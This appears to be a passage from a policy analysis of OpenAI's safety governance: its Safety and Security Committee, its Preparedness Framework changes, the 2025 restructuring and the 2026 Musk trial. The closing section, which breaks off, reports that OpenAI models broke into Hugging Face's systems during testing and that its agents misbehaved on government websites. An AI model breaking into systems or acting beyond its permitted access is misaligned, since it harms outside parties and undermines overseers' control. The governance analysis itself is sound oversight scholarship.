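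Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law, that a company's safety practices are "absolutely not what they would choose" without competitors close behind (Frazier and Adler, 2025). In what he calls "regretful racing", each company fears that slowing down would hand the lead to someone less careful. A director who accepts that reasoning might not delay a release that worries them, so an independent board only partly counters this pressure.

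The Charter's stop-and-assist promise is compatible with the 2025 clause, because the promise applies to a careful rival and the clause to a careless one. But OpenAI had now set out in some detail how it might relax its standards because of a competitor, and it still had no procedure for carrying out the stop-and-assist promise.

The revision changed several other things that affected the directors:

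| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks the policy tracks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Routine information for directors | Monthly reports, and documents without having to ask | "Visibility into processes", and reports on request |
| Outside checks | Audits, including at the board's request | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them |
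| Models with critical abilities | Development continues only if safeguards bring the risk down to high | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

The directors kept their power to reverse a decision, but OpenAI promised them less information in the written policy. The committee may still have received monthly reports, since OpenAI had said in September 2024 that it would get regular ones. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the list because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm, and said it would handle persuasion through usage rules and misuse investigations. The full board could still use its general powers to object to a manipulative model.

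The new wording was stricter on models with critical abilities. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent analysis, noted that the company had not yet worked out which safeguards such models would need. Adler was "overall happy" that OpenAI had updated the policy but accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it had dropped a promise to test versions of its models that staff had specially trained for dangerous tasks.

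It is unclear whether the SSC approved any of this. In September 2024 OpenAI said the committee would approve a new, unified safety framework for model launches. Yet under the April 2025 policy, the SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and management makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the revision, does not mention the committee, though its thanks to "internal teams" may include it.

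### The code red and GPT-5.2

In November 2025, Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's best model on many standard tests. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Fortune (2025) reported that he told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, later said the company had declared code reds before, whenever it wanted a "focusing effort" on one subject, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

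Four days after the memo, The Verge cited unnamed sources as saying that OpenAI had moved the release of its next model, GPT-5.2, forward from later in December to 9 December (summarised in Sun, 2025). OpenAI released the model on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products and business applications, denied that the code red had set the date. It had helped with the release, she said, "but that’s not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". OpenAI had been building the model for many months. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, observed that the model must have existed before Altman's memo, because customers had been trying it for several weeks. Simo added that OpenAI released models only when it was confident that staff had followed its safety protocols.

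Her evidence shows that OpenAI did not build GPT-5.2 in ten days, but the company could still have finished the model in November, planned to release it just before Christmas and then brought the launch forward. The Verge's sources predicted the release to within two days, so they evidently knew something about the schedule. OpenAI probably brought the launch forward by a week or more, though the reports do not establish that it cut any safety test to do so.

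There is no evidence that a safety committee ordered the two-day gap between 9 and 11 December, and a release can miss a date leaked to the press for many more ordinary reasons.

During the code red, Altman delayed advertising and work on AI agents so that more people could work on ChatGPT, but he did this because of competition. None of these reports describes the board or the SSC taking part in that decision or in setting the date for GPT-5.2. The committee may have reviewed the model privately, as OpenAI said it did for major releases. If so, it either had no objection or resolved its concerns without stopping the December launch.

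In an interview published five weeks before GPT-5.2, Kolter said that his committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met." O'Brien asked whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings were confidential, and he did not describe any delays until the 2026 trial.

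## The restructuring and the attorneys general, 2024 to 2025

In December 2024, three months after OpenAI gave the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) the power to delay releases, the company proposed a structure in which the nonprofit board would no longer control the business. The committee would probably have lost its power too. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and in October it accepted their conditions for a different restructuring.

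### What investors asked for

OpenAI wanted a new structure mainly because it needed more money. In September 2024 it was raising $6.5 billion by selling convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. The $150 billion valuation depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the cap on investors' profits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure, sources say* (2024). Otherwise, OpenAI and the investors would have to agree on a new valuation, probably a lower one. The round closed in October, and its terms let investors ask for their money back if OpenAI did not finish the change within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024).

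The cap could cost investors a great deal if OpenAI became hugely profitable. An investor with a $1 billion cap whose share of the profits came to $3 billion would lose $2 billion to the nonprofit. With ordinary shares, the investor would keep all $3 billion.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set a tighter deadline when it agreed on 31 March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion, some of it from partners. OpenAI would get $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. But the December payment would fall to $10 billion, a loss of as much as $20 billion, if OpenAI had not completed a recapitalization (a change in who holds which claims on a company) by the end of the year, or by early 2026 in some cases.

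The condition in SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) concerns OpenAI's "economic waterfall", the rules for dividing profits. The announcement does not require the nonprofit to give up control, so OpenAI could apparently have met the condition by removing the profit cap without changing the board's authority over releases.

### What the December plan would have done

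In a post on 27 December, OpenAI (2024) said it planned to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would have owned shares in the PBC and paid for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. It would have had roughly as much say over a model's release as any other minority shareholder.

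OpenAI complained in the same post that its existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". That structure was designed to keep those interests out of the board's decisions. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must weigh investors' interests, and Reuters noted that PBC status does not guarantee that the company's purpose comes first.

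OpenAI did not explain what would happen to the SSC. It could have set up a similar committee on the PBC's board, but the members would have had to weigh the revenue lost to any delay.

The plan came from the nonprofit's directors, who OpenAI said were looking for the structure that would best serve the mission. They may have believed that OpenAI could not pursue that mission without far more capital. Still, they were prepared to give up their veto, and those who defended it were mostly outsiders.

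### Why two states had a say

Shareholders can sue directors who neglect their interests. A charity has no shareholders, and the people it exists to help are often too numerous or too loosely defined to go to court themselves. State law therefore makes the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, responsible for protecting them.

OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents its beneficiaries, "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in his state, even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere.

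Neither office regulates AI models. The attorneys general could influence OpenAI's products only because they could hold the charity's directors to the mission, and those directors controlled the company. If the charity had become a minority shareholder, they could still have supervised its grants but would have had little say over the company's conduct. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who founded the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, explained this in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in November 2025.

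Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports of the planned change but before OpenAI published a proposal. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to judge whether the charity was getting a fair deal. Bonta's office investigated for about a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

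SoftBank's deadline strengthened their position. If either state had sued, OpenAI might eventually have won, but a case that lasted well into 2026 could have cost it the $20 billion.

### The opponents

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024 and asked a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to block the conversion while the case continued. Fortune (2025) reported that she refused in March 2025 because he had not shown he was likely to win. Musk argued that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated money for a particular purpose. The judge thought it was "a toss-up" whether such a trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She offered him an early trial because an unlawful conversion could harm the public.

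That trial took place in spring 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, according to Fortune (2026). So neither the 2025 refusal nor the 2026 verdict settled whether the restructuring was lawful.

Meta also urged California to stop the conversion. Like Musk, who had started his own AI company, Meta would have gained if OpenAI had struggled to raise money. That is a reason to look for critics who had less to gain, though it does not make Musk's and Meta's arguments wrong.

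Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, saw "red flags" in the December plan. He worried that a well-funded nonprofit doing good works elsewhere would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). If he was right, even a generous payment to the nonprofit could not make up for its loss of control, because charitable funding would not give anyone the authority to hold back a dangerous model.

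In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees wrote to the two attorneys general. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, they asked why safeguards that Altman had described to Congress as important in 2023 had become obstacles a year later. They also warned that the restructuring plan would end the attorneys general's power to protect the public from OpenAI's decisions. That argument probably mattered to the two officials, who were deciding whether to object.

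### The reversal in May 2025

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. In *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, OpenAI (2025) credited talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Jennings's office said more bluntly that the change followed "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta. The attorneys general very likely had a large part in the decision, since both OpenAI and Jennings's office credited them.

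OpenAI's managers may have had another reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to defend against a takeover bid by Musk. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites that report and points out that such rights could protect the company's leaders from its largest shareholders even if the directors did little for the mission.

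The profit cap would still be removed. Altman told staff that it had made sense when "it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AI companies. His argument is reasonable up to a point, because competition tends to keep profits down, and a cap has no effect if nobody reaches it. But investors would have had little reason to insist on removing the cap if they had been sure that nobody would reach it.

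A week later, Not For Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general again to say the revised plan was inadequate. The nonprofit could choose the PBC's directors, but once appointed they would not have to put the mission first, although the agreement governing the old subsidiary had required this. The group noted that OpenAI could write a similar duty into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. The attorneys general eventually insisted on such a duty, but only for safety and security.

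### Who owned what after the closing

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the PBC, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chaired both boards, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to health research and to "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks.

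The Foundation gave up its right to all profits above the cap. Before the change, it also reportedly owned only about 2 percent of the equity. Reports in January 2025 put its proposed stake at about $30 billion. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether $130 billion was a fair exchange, because OpenAI has not published how the caps changed after 2019.

The Foundation holds a special class of stock, called Class N, that gives it alone the right to appoint the PBC's directors. Its control therefore does not depend on its 26 percent stake.

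### The terms that affect releases

California and OpenAI signed an agreement on 27 October, published as the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The next day, Delaware issued a statement of no objection with nearly the same conditions. Most of the memorandum's paragraphs don't concern releases, but a few could delay a model's release.

On safety and security matters, the mission is the only thing that the PBC's directors may take into account. They must ignore shareholders' financial interests and everything else. The same rule covers every decision SSC members make in that role.

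Suppose OpenAI expects a new model to earn $500 million in its first month, and testers want that month to check a safeguard. The directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the $500 million against the risk. The rule bars OpenAI's directors from doing so, which removes an important reason for haste. But a director who wants an early release could still point to the number of patients or students the model would help during that month, because the mission is for the public to benefit from AI. The director might also argue that OpenAI needs the revenue to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

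OpenAI agreed that the Safety and Security Committee can require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a release, even if the company's risk thresholds would permit it. For example, if a model scored below the High threshold in every category of the Preparedness Framework and management approved it, the committee could still halt its release.

The wording is less clear about models that OpenAI is training or using internally. The SSC oversees safety practices in both "model development and deployment", but the only halt OpenAI explicitly accepted is a halt to releases. An order to stop a training run would have to count as a mitigation measure.

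The PBC and the nonprofit also promised to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. This could be the most important term. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, management could release a model unless the directors stepped in. If the company now needs the committee's approval first, a committee that is slow, worried or short of information can delay a launch by not giving it.

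However, OpenAI and California added that the right would be "consistent with current practice", meaning the practice before the restructuring. The committee may already have been approving major releases, whatever OpenAI's written policy required, or the new right may be the old power to intervene described in stronger terms. The contract would settle the question, but OpenAI had still not published it by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

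The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit board but not on the PBC's. He can attend all the PBC board's meetings and receives whatever information its directors get. That should make it harder to exclude him the way Altman excluded the outside directors before ChatGPT's launch. But this access guarantees him only what the PBC's directors see, so he won't learn through it about a problem that management reports to neither board.

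The nonprofit board can appoint and remove the PBC's directors. Replacing them is a slow way to influence a launch, and until the two boards have different members, the directors would largely be dismissing themselves.

Other shareholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation opposed a removal and each share carried one vote, owners of about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it. The Foundation would also choose the replacement, so shareholders are unlikely to take over the board this way, but a director who kept blocking profitable products might worry about being removed.

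The PBC must publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will follow, which preserves the Charter's stop-and-assist promise. An official in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". But OpenAI did not put the promise in the PBC's certificate, where it would have bound the directors more firmly.

### What was new

The power to halt a release was not new. The memorandum states that the SSC "has and will continue to have" this authority.

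| | Before October 2025 | Under the restructuring agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a release | The SSC and the full board could do it under OpenAI's own policies | The SSC keeps the power, and the nonprofit must notify the attorney general before any material change to it |
| A model below the risk thresholds | The board could stop it using its general powers | The SSC can explicitly stop it |
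| The company's legal priorities | The mission came first in every decision | Only the mission counts on safety and security; directors balance interests on everything else |
| Running the business | The nonprofit board could give direct orders | The nonprofit appoints and can remove the PBC's directors |
| The SSC's chair | Had no separate role at the company | Sits only on the nonprofit board and observes the PBC board |

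The biggest gain was that OpenAI could no longer quietly weaken the SSC. In April 2025 it had revised the Preparedness Framework and promised the directors less routine information, and it had needed no one's permission. Now it must notify California before materially changing the SSC's authority. The state's attorney general can take a dispute to court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent.

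In return, the nonprofit lost some of its grounds for holding back a product. Before the restructuring, its board could do so for any reason that served the mission. In 2022, for example, the directors could have delayed ChatGPT if they thought it would set off a race between AI companies. Today they would first have to establish that fear of a race is a "safety and security" concern, and OpenAI could reply that it is a matter of business strategy.

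### The weaknesses

OpenAI and the attorneys general did not define "safety and security" in the memorandum. The SSC's powers come partly from a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. A broad definition would let the committee intervene in almost anything, including products that encourage emotional dependence or mislead voters, while a narrow one might force it to wait for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

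Professor Alnoor Ebrahim raised a related concern, telling Fortune (2026) that because the mission does not explicitly refer to safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it." The one-sentence version of the mission does leave out safety, but the nonprofit's 2020 certificate, which the podcast's host read out to Whitmer, also refers to efforts to "safely develop and distribute" AI. A court could use that wording and the separate rule on safety decisions, so the vague scope of "safety and security" seems the more serious problem.

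The two boards were also nearly the same. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors, all except Kolter, sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI said the overlap was meant "to avoid fragmented governance", and it has some merit, since directors who know the business can spot problems that a separate board would miss. But a nonprofit veto exists for cases where the two boards disagree. Three of the SSC's four members sat on both boards, so if they rejected a launch as Foundation directors, they would also have to deal with the lost sales as PBC directors.

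The attorneys general required a second director to leave the PBC's board within a year. They also required annual training for directors who serve on both boards, though the PBC's own compliance chief helps provide it. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not answer its questions about how the Foundation would stay independent.

The SSC had no staff of its own. Whitmer said that leaving the work to "four volunteer corporate directors" would be "a big failure mode". Under the memorandum, however, the PBC must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit board has the final word if the two disagree. If the committee lacks experts, that is probably because the nonprofit board has not demanded them.

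Money might also affect the Foundation's judgment. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this would encourage the nonprofit to favour speed. The incentive is real but probably weak for any one release, since a month's delay would rarely matter much over 15 years. The nonprofit also stood to gain from enormous success under the old profit cap.

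A bigger gap is that the SSC does not oversee Microsoft, which can use OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032 and can independently sell products based on it. The SSC oversees only OpenAI and the companies it controls. The memorandum would not prevent another episode like Microsoft's unapproved test of an early GPT-4 in India, although OpenAI's private contracts with Microsoft might.

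Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. This was a fair claim about releases at the time, since Kolter had not yet testified and OpenAI had never named a launch that its directors had delayed.

### Was it an improvement?

Whitmer thought the outcome was clearly better than the December plan. He found it harder to call it "a great deal compared to the status quo", and said it was "just a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been." He also helped write Not For Private Gain's assessment, so its similar conclusion is not independent of his.

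Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have had no power to stop a release, and the attorneys general would have had almost no way to make it try to stop one.

The outcome is harder to compare with the earlier structure because the directors' old powers were stronger formally than in practice. Narrower powers could restrain OpenAI more than the old ones did if the directors use them.

There are some reasons to expect it to be used more. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year, so officials can regularly ask what the SSC has reviewed. They can also sue over a specific broken promise, which is usually easier to prove than directors' neglect of a broad mission. Whitmer thought shareholders might also now have a stronger case if they accused the PBC of putting profit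 ahead of safety.

None of this makes the members willing to stop a product worth billions of dollars. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Whitmer, said they might need "a lot of intestinal fortitude" to do it. Whitmer thought it "not crazy" to consider them quite a good team, but he wanted them to have staff and more colleagues with expertise in AI safety. The restructuring made the nonprofit's veto harder to remove and somewhat easier for outsiders to monitor, but it also limited what the nonprofit could use the veto for.

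### Did the review slow any release?

There is no sign that the nonprofit board restrained deployment during the restructuring. OpenAI released o3, GPT-4.1 and, in August 2025, GPT-5 during Jennings's review, which lasted more than a year. She did not mention a delayed model when she announced the result, and the memorandum sets no condition on any particular product. The attorneys general could have made their approval depend on longer safety tests or a pause before the next major launch, but the published terms cover who may make decisions rather than when models are released.

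The attorneys general did slow the restructuring, which took ten months from OpenAI's announcement of the plan to the closing. OpenAI still met SoftBank's deadline. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Altman had told staff in May that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power and was already limiting how much customers could use its models. The restructuring therefore probably made it easier for OpenAI to release models quickly in 2026.

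## Sworn evidence of delayed releases in the 2026 trial

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), would not say in November 2025 whether the committee had ever held back a model. On 12 May 2026, he answered under oath at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in Oakland, California. His testimony is the most direct evidence that the nonprofit has delayed releases.

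### Kolter's answer

Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the trial transcript, in which Kolter said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that "many other times" the committee had "inquired about information or asked for more data prior to final review", which "wound up actually causing a delay of the model as well." He also testified that the committee met no pushback when it used its authority. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, also reported two formal requests.

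Kolter had been a director since August 2024 and was still on the board when he testified for the defence, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse. Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman of putting profit ahead of safety, so testimony about a committee that delayed models helped the defence. Kolter told jurors, "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety."

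His position is a reason for caution, though less about the two formal requests than about the rest of his testimony. The two requests very probably happened, because a false answer would have been risky. The other committee members and OpenAI's executives would know if he had invented them, and there would presumably be emails or minutes. The words "many" and "causing" are vaguer, and a friendly witness could stretch both without lying.

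Kolter's answer is also a reason to be cautious about relying on the public record. Some of the "many" delays he described had probably happened before Robert Weissman of Public Citizen said in 2025 that there was no evidence of the nonprofit imposing its values on the company. Weissman was right about what outsiders could see, but OpenAI had not told the public about the committee's part in the delays.

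### Do these delays count as restraint?

The five questions about restraint have somewhat different answers for the formal requests and the requests for information.

| Question | Two formal requests for delay | Requests for more information |
|---|---|---|
| Did the committee have the power to stop the release? | Yes, from September 2024 | Yes, from September 2024 |
| Did it have the information? | Apparently enough to object | Not at first, so it asked |
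| Did it use the power? | Yes | Indirectly, by not finishing its review |
| Did a date move? | Very probably, since Kolter described no resistance | Yes, according to Kolter |
| Did the overall pace change? | Unknown | Unknown |

To count as restraint, a delay must also have held back a release that would otherwise have gone ahead, and it must have lasted long enough to matter. In his published answers, Kolter does not identify the models or say how long any delay lasted. Four months after the trial, Not For Private Gain wrote that it still lacked details about when and why the committee had used its powers.

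The reasons for a delay could vary widely. Kolter had told O'Brien in 2025 that the committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from biological weapons to the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. A delay over a missing safeguard against weapons would matter much more than one over an incomplete table of test results.

Kolter might honestly describe a release as delayed whether or not the committee had restrained OpenAI. The delay was restraint if the committee asked for an extra test and engineers used the added week to fix a fault the test exposed, but not if OpenAI would have spent that week waiting for servers anyway.

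Even so, the committee has probably restrained at least one release. Suppose "many" meant only four, making six delays in all. If each had an independent one-in-four chance of meeting the full definition, there would be about an 82 percent chance that at least one did. The chances are not fully independent, because managers may have routinely left spare time in the schedule for the committee's questions, in which case perhaps none of the delays postponed a launch beyond the date they really expected.

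The delays Kolter had in mind might include one that is publicly known. In July 2025 OpenAI was a week from publishing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, when Altman postponed it. He said the team needed more time for safety tests and to review "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Extra caution made sense because OpenAI could not withdraw the model once people had copies. It released the model in early August, about three weeks late. The delay was a clear case of restraint if the committee demanded it, but not if staff asked for more time and Altman agreed, and his announcement is consistent with both.

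Kolter's mention of a "final review" also suggests that the committee may have been a stronger check than OpenAI's written policy of April 2025 provided for. Under that policy, management could release a model unless the directors stepped in. Yet if a request for data was enough to delay a launch, managers were apparently waiting for the committee to finish. Kolter had told O'Brien that the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The committee's approval may therefore have been necessary in practice even before OpenAI promised it in a contract.

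Altman's testimony the same day addressed another possible weakness, that Microsoft might sell a model the committee had held back. He said Microsoft could commercialise OpenAI's technology only as far as OpenAI did so itself or with other partners. KTVU quotes him as saying that if OpenAI kept some research off the market for safety reasons, "Microsoft doesn't get that either." That would close much of the gap that the India test exposed in 2022. But he was talking about technology OpenAI had decided not to sell, and different terms may apply to a model whose release it has only delayed.

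### Why nobody pushed back

Managers may have complied because they respected the committee. They also had little to gain from a fight, because the committee could halt the release anyway. Since October 2025, California's attorney general might also have learned of a refusal, because the office can meet regularly with the company and the nonprofit. A polite request from the committee could therefore work much like an order.

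Or the committee may have asked for too little to be worth resisting. Managers would be unlikely to argue over a three-day delay in a quiet month, or over a test that their own safety staff already wanted. The directors may also have asked only for delays they expected to get. Such requests would have almost no effect on the pace of releases.

The best test of whether managers deferred to the committee would be a request that was hard to grant. In December 2025, OpenAI was hurrying to answer Google's Gemini 3, and a two-week delay to GPT-5.2 would have hurt the company. Managers who accepted such a delay without complaint would have shown real deference, but there is no sign that the committee asked for one.

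Kolter had been on the board for about 21 months when he testified, and OpenAI released o3, GPT-5 and many other models in that time. The committee's two formal requests are few by comparison, but they do not prove that it was timid, because a committee that can delay a launch by asking a question rarely needs to make a formal request.

### "A grantmaking organization"

Bret Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit's board and the company's, finished testifying that same morning. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not. According to the transcript Not For Private Gain quotes, he called the company "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and said the nonprofit was "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization".

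The group thought this ignored what OpenAI had promised the attorneys general. That criticism is a little harsh, because the question was about researchers, and the company does employ them. Taylor also testified that the nonprofit and the company had the same mission, California Insider reported. But only seven months earlier, OpenAI had agreed that a committee of the nonprofit would oversee the company's safety work. It is odd that Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit, left this out when he described what the nonprofit does.

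Kolter's answer matters more because the committee has no staff of its own. He testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but they work for the company he oversees. He also confirmed that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months before the trial. By September 2026, the nonprofit had hired several people to make grants, but Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that any of the nonprofit's staff helped with oversight.

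Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman why the nonprofit had gone so long without full-time employees. Altman replied that its wealth was in shares it could not easily sell, and that it had only recently become able to make grants, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). This is a good explanation for the lack of grantmakers, but it does not explain the lack of people to check safety reports, because the company had already promised to provide the nonprofit with staff.

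Molo also pointed out that Altman sits on the board that chooses the chief executive, and asked whether he would ever fire himself. "I have no current plans to do so," Altman said. Firing the chief executive is the board's most drastic power, and Altman is now one of the directors who hold it, though he cannot block the others' votes.

### The expert on nonprofit boards

Musk's side hired David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to explain how a charity's board should behave. Piedmont Exedra reported that he charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000. He had never testified as an expert before.

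Schizer said that directors oversee a charity's officers rather than manage the organisation. He said they may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, and should not accept one who does not give them complete and reliable information. He applied the same standard to the alleged release of GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. He also thought the nonprofit had given up valuable rights in its 2023 deal with Microsoft and in the 2025 restructuring without properly working out what it was getting in return.

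All of this depended on facts that Molo asked Schizer to assume. Cross-examining him, Microsoft's lawyer Randall Jackson stressed that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand AI to assess a board's responsibilities. He was mostly right, because although someone needs technical knowledge to decide whether a new version of a model requires another review, they don't need it to decide whether a chief executive may mislead directors about it.

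The nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, and Jackson's main argument was to ask whether there was any part of its mission that it could not afford to pursue. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had even more if the board had done its job. Neither point has much to do with releases, because the nonprofit's wealth does not make the safety reports its directors receive any more accurate.

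According to the Bay Area news site Local News Matters, OpenAI called its own experts to rebut Schizer. Daniel Hemel, a law professor at New York University, found that 92 of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries. Most of the charities he examined had less control over their subsidiaries than OpenAI's nonprofit has over its company. John Coates of Harvard Law School said Schizer was repeatedly wrong and disputed his view that the deals had been unfair to the nonprofit.

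Hemel's evidence shows that it is not unusual for a charity to control a large business. One of his examples was the trust that owns the Hershey chocolate company and runs a school for underprivileged children. But its trustees do not have to decide whether a new product could help someone attack a power grid, so the comparison is of little use in judging how OpenAI's directors handle dangerous products.

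Schizer's standard is more useful when applied to Kolter's testimony. If the committee often had to ask for more data before its final review, the company may often have sent it incomplete files. Or the company may have sent everything it reasonably could, and an expert chair may have thought of further questions. Either would be an improvement on 2022, when the outside directors did not know that ChatGPT was about to launch.

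### A verdict about timing

Musk claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them break the trust. He wanted the defendants to pay as much as $134 billion to the nonprofit. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the 2025 restructuring, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

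On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Elon Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support it (WMOT, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, and he filed in August 2024. OpenAI argued that the three-year period had begun long before August 2021, since his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and OpenAI had set up its for-profit company in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on profits. The judge had twice refused to end the case early, leaving this factual dispute to the jury. The jurors sided with OpenAI on the first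 question of the verdict form and did not go on to the others, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

The jurors rejected Musk's account of the timing and did not rule on the rest, so OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt went too far when he said they had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts." Molo was more accurate when he said there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust," though his belief that Musk would have won is only a lawyer's prediction. The jurors also did not have to decide whether Kolter, Altman or the former directors told the truth about safety.

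A full verdict would not have settled whether the board had governed well either. Fortune explained that the jury would have had to decide whether Musk's dealings with the founders had created a charitable trust and, if so, whether Altman and Brockman had violated it. Jurors could have found that no trust existed and still thought the directors incompetent at overseeing releases. They could also have found that Altman and Brockman had violated the trust by enriching themselves, even if the SSC had delayed every model that needed delaying.

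The judge had also kept the dangers of AI out of the trial. Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman — Day 4* reports that she stopped one witness from discussing catastrophic risks, saying this was "not a trial on the safety of AI". Neither side therefore had much reason to go through the committee's decisions model by model. OpenAI already had a helpful answer from Kolter, and Musk's lawyers might only have drawn out more examples of the committee doing its job. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal, but even a successful appeal would be about when Musk should have sued.

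## Paused training and a withheld model, July to December 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, during testing. Over the next ten weeks, OpenAI paused training twice, delayed one major model and withheld another, the clearest slowdown in its history.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Who or what prompted it, on the public accounts |
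|---|---|---|
| From July | Paused some training of its newest models for two weeks | Management, after the break-in |
| 7 August | Paused some work on a model called Astra and slowed its release | Staff tests and the Preparedness Framework |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest training run | Management, once new safety requirements were in place |
| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra | Management, which judged the safeguards sufficient |
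| 25–26 September | Paused training again | Management, after its agents misbehaved on government websites |
| 28 September | Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns |

### The first pause

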